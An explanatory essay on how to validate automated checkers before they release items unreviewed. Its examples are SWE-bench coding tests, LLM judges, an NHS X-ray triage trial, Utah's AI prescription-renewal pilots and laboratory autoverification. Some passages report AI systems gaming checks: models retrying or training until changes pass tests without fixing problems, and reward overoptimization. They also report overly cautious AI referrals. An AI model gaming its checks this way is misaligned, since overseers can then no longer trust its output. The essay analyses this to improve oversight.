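SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code. The others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything they cover. According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the benchmark, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, passing the first group means that "the edit solves the issue".

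METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked people who run such projects whether they agreed. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes, and merging one adds it to the project.) Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people, and it asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

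The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change is bad. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the corrected figure is 50%. Even after this correction, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

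The correction works like the Rogan–Gladen estimator and assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the changes were good, not 50%. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the corrected figure in the example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty.

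The "roughly half" figure is the share of released items that are defective by the maintainers' standard. The study's data also give a rough estimate of the share of defects that the tests missed. Five models attempted 95 problems each, and the tests rejected about 200 of the resulting changes and passed 265. If all the rejected changes were bad, as METR assumes, and half of those that passed were too, the tests missed about 40% of the bad changes.

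The rejected changes would not all do the same harm. The maintainers rejected some because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and any project would want to stop those. They rejected others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards, which may hardly matter in a script that somebody runs once but matters a lot in a library that volunteers will maintain for twenty years. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but many of the additional passes failed review on code quality alone.

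The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

### Tests that reject good changes

Tests can also block changes that they should release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

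In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that a correct change didn't need. One problem was to make the code-analysis tool Pylint show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working change that uses any other name fails. In another 26 problems, the tests covered more than the description did. For example, one description mentions one fault in a function for modular arithmetic, but the tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

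OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. METR's maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. The results don't necessarily conflict, because METR's sample was small and not random, and one in 27 is consistent with a rate as high as 19%.

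OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

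Many of these tests were again too strict, but some were too lenient and would pass an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers chose the "too lenient" label more often than any other, and the agent-led review put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which lenient tests produce less often, and nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks it didn't flag.

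The best models passed 80.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If 27–34% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks that the models passed make up at least 8–14% of all tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Models may also have seen some of the solutions in training, since the tasks come partly from public code. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled that a later version of the software had added it. Passing that test was evidence that the model remembered the software, which wouldn't help it solve a new problem in a private project.

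OpenAI has an interest in showing that some of its models' failures are the tests' fault, but anyone can check the two examples above against the public code. The tests in those examples checked the right thing, whether the change fixes the problem, but produced the wrong result. Better tests would help there, but they wouldn't do much for the changes that METR's maintainers rejected only for quality. That code worked, as the tests indicated, but the maintainers were deciding whether to adopt it, and comparing outputs can't show whether people will be able to maintain it.

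### When a model may replace a human judge

Researchers use language models, which they call judges, to grade text on qualities that are hard to test for, such as readability. There is often no answer key for scoring a judge, so researchers usually measure how often it agrees with people. But people disagree with one another, which makes it hard to say how much agreement is enough.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The model and at least three people label the same random sample of items. The test then checks whether the model represents the group about as well as each member does.

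Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and the model each label 100 items as sound or defective. To compare the model with Ana, the researchers check, on each item, whether her verdict or the model's agrees with more of the other two people's verdicts. Suppose the model does better on 6 items, Ana does better on 10, and they tie on 84. If ties count for both, the model is at least as good as Ana on 90% of items, and Ana is at least as good as the model on 94%.

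The researchers also choose an allowance, ε, because the model is cheaper. The model beats Ana if a t-test shows that

90% > 94% − ε

with statistical significance. Here the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points. With ε at 20 points, the value that Calderon and colleagues suggest when the people are experts, the model is inside the allowance by four standard errors and wins. With 10 points, their suggestion for crowd workers, it is inside by only 1.5 standard errors, which isn't enough.

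The researchers repeat this for Ben and Chloe and correct for multiple comparisons. The model may replace the human annotators if it beats at least half of them, which here means two of the three.

The suggested allowances are a poor fit for release gates. They are largest for experts because experts cost the most, but experts are often used at a gate because mistakes there are dangerous. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider when choosing ε. The large allowance is also why 50 to 100 items are usually enough for their test. The earlier formula for non-inferiority tests gives about 40 items for a margin of 20 points and about 4,200 for a margin of 2 points, if exactly one of the two does better on 16% of items.

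Rare defects are a bigger problem, because a checker that releases everything can pass. Suppose only one of the 100 items is defective, all three people recognise it, and the model labels every item sound. The model ties with each person on 99 items and loses on one, so it is within even the 10-point allowance by nine standard errors.

Calderon and colleagues tested models on ratings of AI-written summaries. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, did by far the best on consistency because it gave the top score about as often. Across the whole data set, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. The paper proposes a way to reweight skewed labels, but a single defective item provides little information even after reweighting.

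### Results with newer models

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this test, handles skewed labels better and doesn't need the same people to label every item. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how much the agreement changes.

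By default, the model is allowed to increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so agreement with the model included must stay reliably above 0.56. In the example with one defective item, including the model that calls everything sound would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.5. The people agreed perfectly, so the allowance would be zero and the model would fail.

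Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 data sets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of the 17 on which it was tested.

The outcome depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews. On a data set about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and including even the best model reduced it to 0.61. In the earlier study, Calderon and colleagues found differences within a single task. Models that assessed photographs of skin lesions passed on colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. A good result on one question is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both concern the same photograph.

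In a data set on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the human annotators. Only one passed when they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Weak reviewers make both tests easier to pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above that level. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. That threshold rules out random answers, but it is a very low standard for reviewers whose verdicts decide whether a medicine or a software change is safe.

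### Judges that refer uncertain cases

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies selective classification to language models that choose the better of two texts. A model declines to judge a pair when its confidence is low, and the method guarantees a level of agreement with the human majority on the pairs it does judge.

This requires a good measure of confidence, which the model's own estimate doesn't provide. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time, but the probability it gave its verdicts was off by about 22 percentage points on average, and was usually too high. Jung and colleagues instead make the model imitate five different annotators. For each annotator, they show the model five of that person's choices and then ask for a verdict. If the five verdicts differ, confidence is low. This method reduced the average error in the confidence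 estimate to about 10 points.

They then set the confidence threshold on items labelled by people, using the same stepwise procedure as Learn then Test. To save money, a small model judges first and passes uncertain items to a larger one. If the largest of the three models is also unsure, no verdict is recorded and the item would go to a person.

In an experiment with summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement, with at most a 10% chance of missing that target. They split the data at random 1,000 times, each time using 500 items to set the thresholds. The models reached the target in 90.8% of runs and judged 55.7% of the items. GPT-4-turbo never reached it when it had to judge every item. When the researchers chose the loosest threshold that gave GPT-4-turbo 90% agreement on the 500 items, with no allowance for chance, it reached the target on new items in only 47.5% of runs.

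A release gate would usually need much more than 90% agreement. Limiting disagreement to 0.1%, with the same 90% assurance, takes about 2,300 confident verdicts with no disagreements. Release verdicts would also have to be calibrated separately, because a judge that is very accurate when it holds items could meet the overall target even if its release verdicts were unreliable.

Even perfect agreement with people wouldn't show that a judge's verdicts were correct. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, people are right about 95% of items, and the judge agrees with them on 90%. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if it repeats all their mistakes, to 95%, if it disagrees with them whenever they are wrong.

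Omar and colleagues could check this on one set of small photographs whose correct labels were known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people label photographs of cats and aeroplanes correctly 94% of the time, and many of their mistakes are probably slips that other people don't repeat. The contaminated potassium sample, by contrast, could mislead everyone, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with people.

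### Errors that checkers share

Two checkers that each miss 5% of defects miss 0.25% together if their errors are independent and the gate releases an item only when both accept it. If they miss exactly the same defects, they still miss 5%. In between, the result depends on the correlation c between their misses. If each misses a share m, both miss

m² + c·m(1 − m).

| Correlation between misses | Defects both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
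|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of defects that get through. The second checker also causes more sound items to be held by mistake. If each checker wrongly holds 20% of sound items and these errors are independent, the two together hold 36%.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent.

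Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies.

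Adding another good model to a gate may therefore improve its safety less than hoped. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. These studies predate the current models, and multiple-choice questions differ from defects in software or medicine, so we can't assume the 60% figure applies to a release gate.

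When one model writes a change and a similar model checks it, both may misread the specification in the same way, and the checker will then approve the resulting defect. Tests written by the first model can contain the same error. A checker that misses 5% of the defects in human-written code may therefore miss a much larger share of the defects in code from a closely related model. Measuring that share requires testing the checker on that model's own defects.

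A team that wants credit for using two checkers has to run both on the same defective items and measure the share that both miss. Showing that this share is below 0.25% takes about 1,200 defective items with no joint misses. Showing that each checker alone misses less than 5% takes only about 60 items, but multiplying the two limits to get 0.25% assumes that the checkers' misses are independent, which the team needs to prove.

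### When the producer adapts to the checker

When a code change fails a test, the programmer revises it and tries again, whereas a blood sample doesn't change in response to a laboratory's rules. An AI model can revise and retry many times. These repeated attempts may make the checker's measured error rate misleading, even if nobody intends to cheat.

Suppose a model always solves half of its tasks and can never solve the other half. The tests accept every correct change and 5% of incorrect ones. If the model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the tests release 50 correct changes and, on average, 2.5 incorrect ones, so about 5% of released changes are bad. Now suppose the model may make up to 20 independent attempts at each task. On an impossible task, the chance that at least one incorrect attempt passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tests now release an average of 32 incorrect changes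 along with the 50 correct ones, so about 39% of released changes are bad, even though the tests still catch 95% of incorrect attempts.

In practice, the attempts are not independent, because the model can learn from each failure. If it fixes the real problem, the feedback improves the released changes. If it can't, the feedback may lead it to changes that pass the tests without fixing the problem, which raises the 5% miss rate. Training a model to pass a checker has a similar effect across millions of attempts, and the model carries what it learned into new tasks.

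In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large scoring model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. At first, both scores rose. With more optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's score began to fall. The researchers treated the large model's score as the true measure of quality, so they could see the decline. At a release gate, the team would see only the checker's rising scores unless somebody also examined the released items.

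The description of the checker's domain should therefore include the producer, the number of attempts it gets and the feedback it receives. A miss rate measured on first attempts doesn't cover twentieth attempts, and one measured before a model trained against the checker doesn't cover what the model produces afterwards. The team needs to measure the rate again on items from the adapted producer, using verdicts that played no part in its training. It can also keep a separate set of tests whose results the producer never receives. If the pass rate rises on the tests that give feedback but not on the separate set, the producer has probably learned to satisfy the checker without improving its work. Once the team uses results from the separate set to choose between versions of the producer, it will need a new set.

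## Trial runs in which a human still decides

A team can test a checker on live items while people still make the decisions. In a silent trial, the checker judges a copy of each item and logs its verdict, and reviewers decide as usual without seeing the log. Afterwards the team compares the two sets of verdicts and asks experts to settle the disagreements.

In a staged handover, the checker gains authority gradually. At first, a person approves each verdict before it takes effect. Later, people review verdicts after they take effect, and in the end they review only a sample.

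### What live items add

Live items are better evidence of domain match than a collected test set because nobody chose them. They arrive with the usual share of defects, so the team can measure how many of the items the checker would release are defective without estimating the defect rate. They also pass through the real equipment, with its missing fields and unfamiliar codes. If the Mayo Clinic had run its checker silently on the new instruments while technologists reviewed every result, the checker would have passed haemolysed samples that the technologists held, and those disagreements would have led staff to the new message.

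A collected test set can also come from a different job from the one the system will do. When the company Doctronic asked Utah to let its AI system renew prescriptions, it pointed to a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, according to the application attached to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while renewals are for conditions that a doctor is already treating. When doctors reviewed the system's live renewals, the first reviewer agreed with 91% of them, though this figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as the 99.2%.

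A silent trial covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. It also can't show how people will respond once the checker's verdicts take effect, for example whether patients learn which answers get a prescription renewed. And live items don't come with known correct answers, so the team has to decide which ones experts will examine.

### A year of chest X-rays at five NHS sites

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. Commercial software, Annalise CXR Enterprise, classified 63,083 chest X-rays of adults as normal or abnormal, and the researchers compared its classifications with the radiologists' reports. The two approximate figures in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

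| Group | X-rays |
|---|---|
| All X-rays | 63,083 |
| Software called abnormal | 50,661 |
| Software called normal | 12,422 |
| Software called normal, report labelled normal | about 11,670 |
| Software called normal, report labelled abnormal | about 750 |
| Clinically significant misses after expert review | 31 |

The software would have released 12,422 of the 63,083 X-rays without a radiologist, and 31 of those releases were misses, a rate of 0.25%, or one in 400. With only 31 misses, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.17% and 0.35%. The reported rate of 0.05% is lower because it divides the misses by all 63,083 X-rays, including 50,661 that the software could not have falsely released because they would have gone to a radiologist anyway.

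As with the hypothetical checker earlier, the 0.05% figure is for calculating total harm, and the 0.25% figure is the relevant one for a doctor who receives a released X-ray.

The 31 misses would also be too few to compare the hospitals. If they were evenly spread, each site would have about six, and chance alone could easily make one site look twice as bad as another.

The researchers used a language-processing program to label the reports as normal or abnormal. Such a program can mistake "the earlier pneumonia has cleared" for a report of pneumonia. If the X-ray software had correctly called that image normal, its verdict would then look like a miss. The researchers excluded 412 labelling errors. If all of them were among the roughly 750 apparent misses, more than half of those misses weren't real, and about 340 remained. Experts judged 31 of the remaining misses clinically significant.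 The rest were presumably harmless abnormalities or cases where the experts agreed with the software.

Excluding these errors was reasonable, but the program can also make the opposite error and label a report of a tumour as normal. If the software missed the same tumour, the two would appear to agree, and no expert would look at the case. This probably hid few misses. If the program mislabelled 5% of such reports, the true number of misses would be about 33 instead of 31.

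The larger gap is findings that both the radiologist and the software missed. The experts reviewed only the X-rays on which the two disagreed, so nobody rechecked the roughly 11,670 on which they agreed. Even if experts examined a random 1,000 of these and found nothing significant, the rest could still contain about 35 misses, more than the trial found. These shared misses don't make the software worse than the radiologist, but they count toward the share of released X-rays that are wrong, so the 0.25% is a minimum.

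Storey and colleagues suggest that the software could move probably normal X-rays down the reporting queue. This is much safer than leaving them unread, because a radiologist could still find the 31 abnormalities, only later. They estimate that 18.5% of the X-rays could be moved, which is the share that both the software and the report called normal. In live use, the software would move all 19.7% that it called normal, because the reports would not have been written yet.

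### Utah's pilot for prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic hands prescription renewals over to AI in stages. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) presented it in January as the country's first state-approved programme of its kind.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of an earlier prescription. The system checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. It then asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If everything seems in order, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

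Despite the word "draft" in its title, the state and Doctronic signed the contract in October 2025. It divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

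Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relying on Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The contract requires review for the first 250 patients in all. Its drug list has nine classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions in each would mean 2,250 reviews.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, but under the contract, doctors review every decision in that phase and sampling begins only in phase three. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so practice may later differ from the signed version.

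The 250 patients also have to cover the 192 drugs named in the contract, which range from melatonin to the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. That is an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Even if every drug were equally likely to come up and each patient renewed one, about 52 of the 192 would not appear. Real requests probably cluster on common drugs, which would leave more of the list untested. Evidence about one blood pressure tablet may carry over to a similar one, but it is weak evidence about rivaroxaban, for which the right dose can depend on the patient's kidney function.

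### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

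For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows.

| System's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second accepted | 43 |
| Renew | Neither accepted | 22 |
| Refer | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Refer | Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is generous, because a second opinion on only the disputed renewals can raise agreement but never lower it. Suppose the second doctor had reviewed all the renewals and also wanted more information in 9% of them, including the 3% that neither doctor accepted. Then both doctors would have accepted only 85%. But a renewal can be right even if a doctor wanted more information, so 85% would be too low an estimate of the system's accuracy.

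The sample was also small. If the figures came from 250 requests, for example, there would have been 180 recommended renewals, including about five that neither doctor accepted. The true share could then be as high as about 6%.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors on a published risk scale, and none was above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring, but the pilot didn't test the system on its own, because a licensed practitioner had to authorise every prescription. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

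The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. In October 2026, about a year after the parties signed the contract, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation. The state has also started an independent evaluation, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, lists outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot.

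### Problems with the doctors' reviews

The doctors in the pilot see the system's recommendation before they decide. People tend to go along with a computer's suggestion, so this can make the system look better than it is. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recommended renewals are wrong, and a doctor who decided each case alone would stop 30 of them. If a doctor who sees the recommendation first stops only 16, measured agreement is 98.4% instead of 97%, although the system is no better. Doctronic's reviewers did question 9% of renewals, so they weren't approving everything, but nobody can tell from that figure how many they would have questioned without seeing the recommendation.

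The company could find out by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases until the doctor has decided. In those cases, the pilot would work like a silent trial and wouldn't delay any prescriptions.

Hiding the recommendation wouldn't help with missing information, because the reviewers judged each renewal on what the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the doctor and the system could both approve an unsafe renewal. Finding such errors requires comparing a sample of renewals, including some on which everyone agreed, with the patients' medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to those records, and the state's slides list improved record requirements among the changes.

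The reviewers also work for Doctronic, which charged $4 per renewal when the pilot began and benefits if the system can work with fewer doctors. There is no evidence that this influenced their judgements, but it could have, because many of them were matters of discretion, such as whether a six-month-old blood test is recent enough. The second doctors mostly agreed with the system rather than with the first doctors, and an outsider can't tell whether the first doctors were too cautious or the second ones too lenient.

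Utah has arranged more independent oversight for some newer pilots. In October, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI prescribes acne creams and gels, and a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee its reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also plans to use third-party evaluators in its expanded programme.

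### A count of cases as the trigger

Phase one ends after a fixed number of patients, however many errors the doctors find. The contract lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass marks. A system that made 20 errors in 250 cases would finish phase one as quickly as one that made none. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would put an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate. But if the system refers 28% of patients, doctors have only 180 renewals to judge, and even if all of them are correct, the limit is about 1.7%.

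State officials don't treat the count as sufficient. In April, after the medical board asked them to suspend the pilot, they replied that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which contains the reply, sets no numerical threshold for consistent safety. Officials can therefore respond to a problem that nobody foresaw, but nobody can check afterwards whether the system met the standard.

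Another Utah pilot does set numerical standards. The company Legion may use AI to renew certain psychiatric medicines, and doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet by the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's published results would fail the first standard at either 91% or the more generous 97%.

Legion's thresholds apply to the observed disagreement rate, though, and chance can change that rate a lot in a sample of 250 requests. A system with four disagreements would pass, but that result is consistent with a true rate of about 3.6%. A system with a true rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing.

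An overall agreement rate can also combine minor and serious errors. In Doctronic's results, the first doctor agreed with about 85% of all decisions, but more than half of the disagreements were over referrals that the doctor found too cautious. Those patients had to wait for a doctor, which is much less serious than getting a drug they should have stopped taking. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe for independent use.

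### What a handover criterion should contain

A sound criterion would cap the rate of false releases and count unnecessary referrals separately. The cap would depend on how much harm a false release could do, and the upper confidence limit on the false-release rate would have to be below it. The cap would also determine how many cases the trial needs. The reviewers would be independent of the company, decide each case without seeing the system's verdict, and check a sample of the cases where they and the system agreed against outside records.

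The evidence also has to cover each group of drugs the system will renew alone. Suppose Utah would accept one false release in 100 for antihistamines but only one in 1,000 for drugs that prevent blood clots. Showing that the system meets these limits would take about 300 antihistamine renewals and 3,000 anti-clotting renewals, all without an error. At a renewal rate of 72%, 3,000 renewals would require about 4,200 requests for the five anti-clotting drugs on Doctronic's list, more than three times the number of patients in the first two phases across all drugs. It would be sensible to let the system renew antihistamines alone first, while doctors keep reviewing renewals of the anti-clotting drugs.

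The amount of evidence needed can depend on the potential harm, as Nolla's pilot shows. Doctors review only its first 100 patients in advance, and even if all 100 prescriptions were correct, the true error rate could still be 3%. But the pilot covers eight medicines that patients put on their skin, and the company says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. That error rate might be acceptable for these medicines, but it would be far too high for rivaroxaban.

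The criterion should apply to one version of the system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests after seeing which referrals were too cautious. The table above lists 87 overly cautious referrals and 193 appropriate ones. If a new version renewed 80 of the 87 but also 20 of the 193, renewals that doctors would reject would rise from 22 to 42 per 1,000 requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. It also quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford University warning about "scope creep", in which vendors make significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first received.

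Someone other than the company should decide whether the system has met the criterion. August AI, which has another new refill pilot in Utah, needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. The approval should list the events that would bring back full review, such as one serious false release or a change to the system.

Those events must be ones people are likely to notice. If the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors sample 5% of them, they see 50. At a false release rate of 1%, a month's sample has a 60% chance of containing no errors. Combining several months of samples would help, as would reviewing more renewals of the riskiest drugs. In phase two, doctors see every decision, but the contract sets no deadline for their reviews. A review within two days could stop most of a 90-day course of the wrong drug, while one after two months could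 stop only the last third.

A strict criterion can also harm patients, because those who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine. Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that many patients have trouble reaching a doctor because of distance or cost, and that doctors often do renewals as unpaid extra work. Doctronic's application adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If 3% of ordinary renewals are wrong, holding the system to 0.1% could keep patients from a service that is safer than the one they have. The pilot's agreement rates don't show whether the system is safer, because they come from doctors reviewing its detailed histories rather than renewing prescriptions as they normally would. To measure the difference, independent doctors could review a random mix of ordinary renewals and Doctronic's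 without knowing which were which.

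## Records of checkers that already release without review

Clinical laboratories have released results without review for many years, and some software companies now do the same with code changes. Their records cover far more items than most trials do, but the problems recorded are mainly the ones somebody noticed.

### The rules for one potassium result

*Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (Marquardt, Stang and colleagues, 2019) explains how a laboratory should design and test its rules for automatic release. The guideline, AUTO15, covers seven fields, including chemistry and haematology, and CLSI reaffirmed it without changes in June 2025. Under the guideline, any analyser message that indicates a malfunction must stop automatic release. To write these rules, staff need the manufacturer's list of the codes the analyser transmits, because these can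 differ from the codes on its screen and between models. Checking such a list would probably have exposed the haemolysis fault at the Mayo Clinic before the new instruments went into use. The guideline also warns that vendors' ready-made rules can be "ineffective and potentially dangerous", because laboratories have different instruments and patients.

The Çanakkale laboratory based its rules on AUTO15 and an earlier CLSI guideline. Suppose an outpatient's potassium level is 4.4 mmol/L, up from 4.0 six weeks ago.

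| Check | What would stop the result | This result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Recent measurements of control samples break statistical limits | Within limits |
| Analyser messages | A clot, residue from the previous sample or another warning | None |
| Haemolysis | An index that is too high or that the analyser can't determine | Low |
| Measuring range | A value outside the range the analyser measures reliably | Inside |
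| Critical value | A level that may need urgent treatment | No |
| Related results | Signs of EDTA contamination or of a delayed sample | None |
| Earlier result | A change of more than 14.4% within 90 days | 10% |
| Reference interval | A value outside it (assumed here to be 3.5–5.1 mmol/L) | Inside |

The software releases a result if it breaks no rule. The alert for a delayed sample goes off when the sample has potassium above 6 mmol/L, very low glucose and little haemolysis. This combination suggests that the sample stood too long, because blood cells use up glucose and leak potassium in a standing tube.

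The limit for the change since the earlier result comes from the formula

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(A² + B²),

where A is the variation of the measurement itself and B is the normal variation within one person, both as percentages. The √2 is there because both results vary. A limit of 14.4% implies a combined variation of about 5.2%. About one in 20 patients whose potassium hasn't really changed will exceed the limit by chance. If this patient's earlier result had been 3.8, the change would have been 15.8%, and a specialist would have reviewed a perfectly normal result.

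Once a result breaks a rule, any repeat of the test also goes to the specialist, even if the repeat looks normal. This keeps staff from rerunning a sample until the software passes it.

### How laboratories validate and retest the rules

Staff in Çanakkale tested the rules on simulated results and then on real samples, including some with added interfering substances. During about six months of validation, the software showed its verdict next to each result, where specialists could see it while reviewing the results themselves. Çinpolat reports that this validation covered about 1.3 million results.

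The specialists found a fault in the rules for potassium and other electrolytes. The laboratory had set the limits slightly wider than the reference interval to allow for measurement error. Unstable voltage or a change in the water's conductivity could shift results slightly, and the software kept releasing them. The laboratory then narrowed the limits to the reference interval, which stops shifted results only if they fall outside it.

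Çinpolat couldn't calculate a false release rate, even with 1.3 million results, because nobody had compared the software's verdict with a specialist's for every sample.

*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a more systematic method used at KingMed, a Chinese laboratory company. Technicians first check on real results that each new rule does what its author intended. Of 833 rules, 51 failed, and the laboratory deleted them. Human error caused nearly two thirds of the failures. For example, a letter in the wrong case could stop a rule from ever producing a warning. This kind of fault is easy to miss because a working rule also produces no warnings when every sample is sound.

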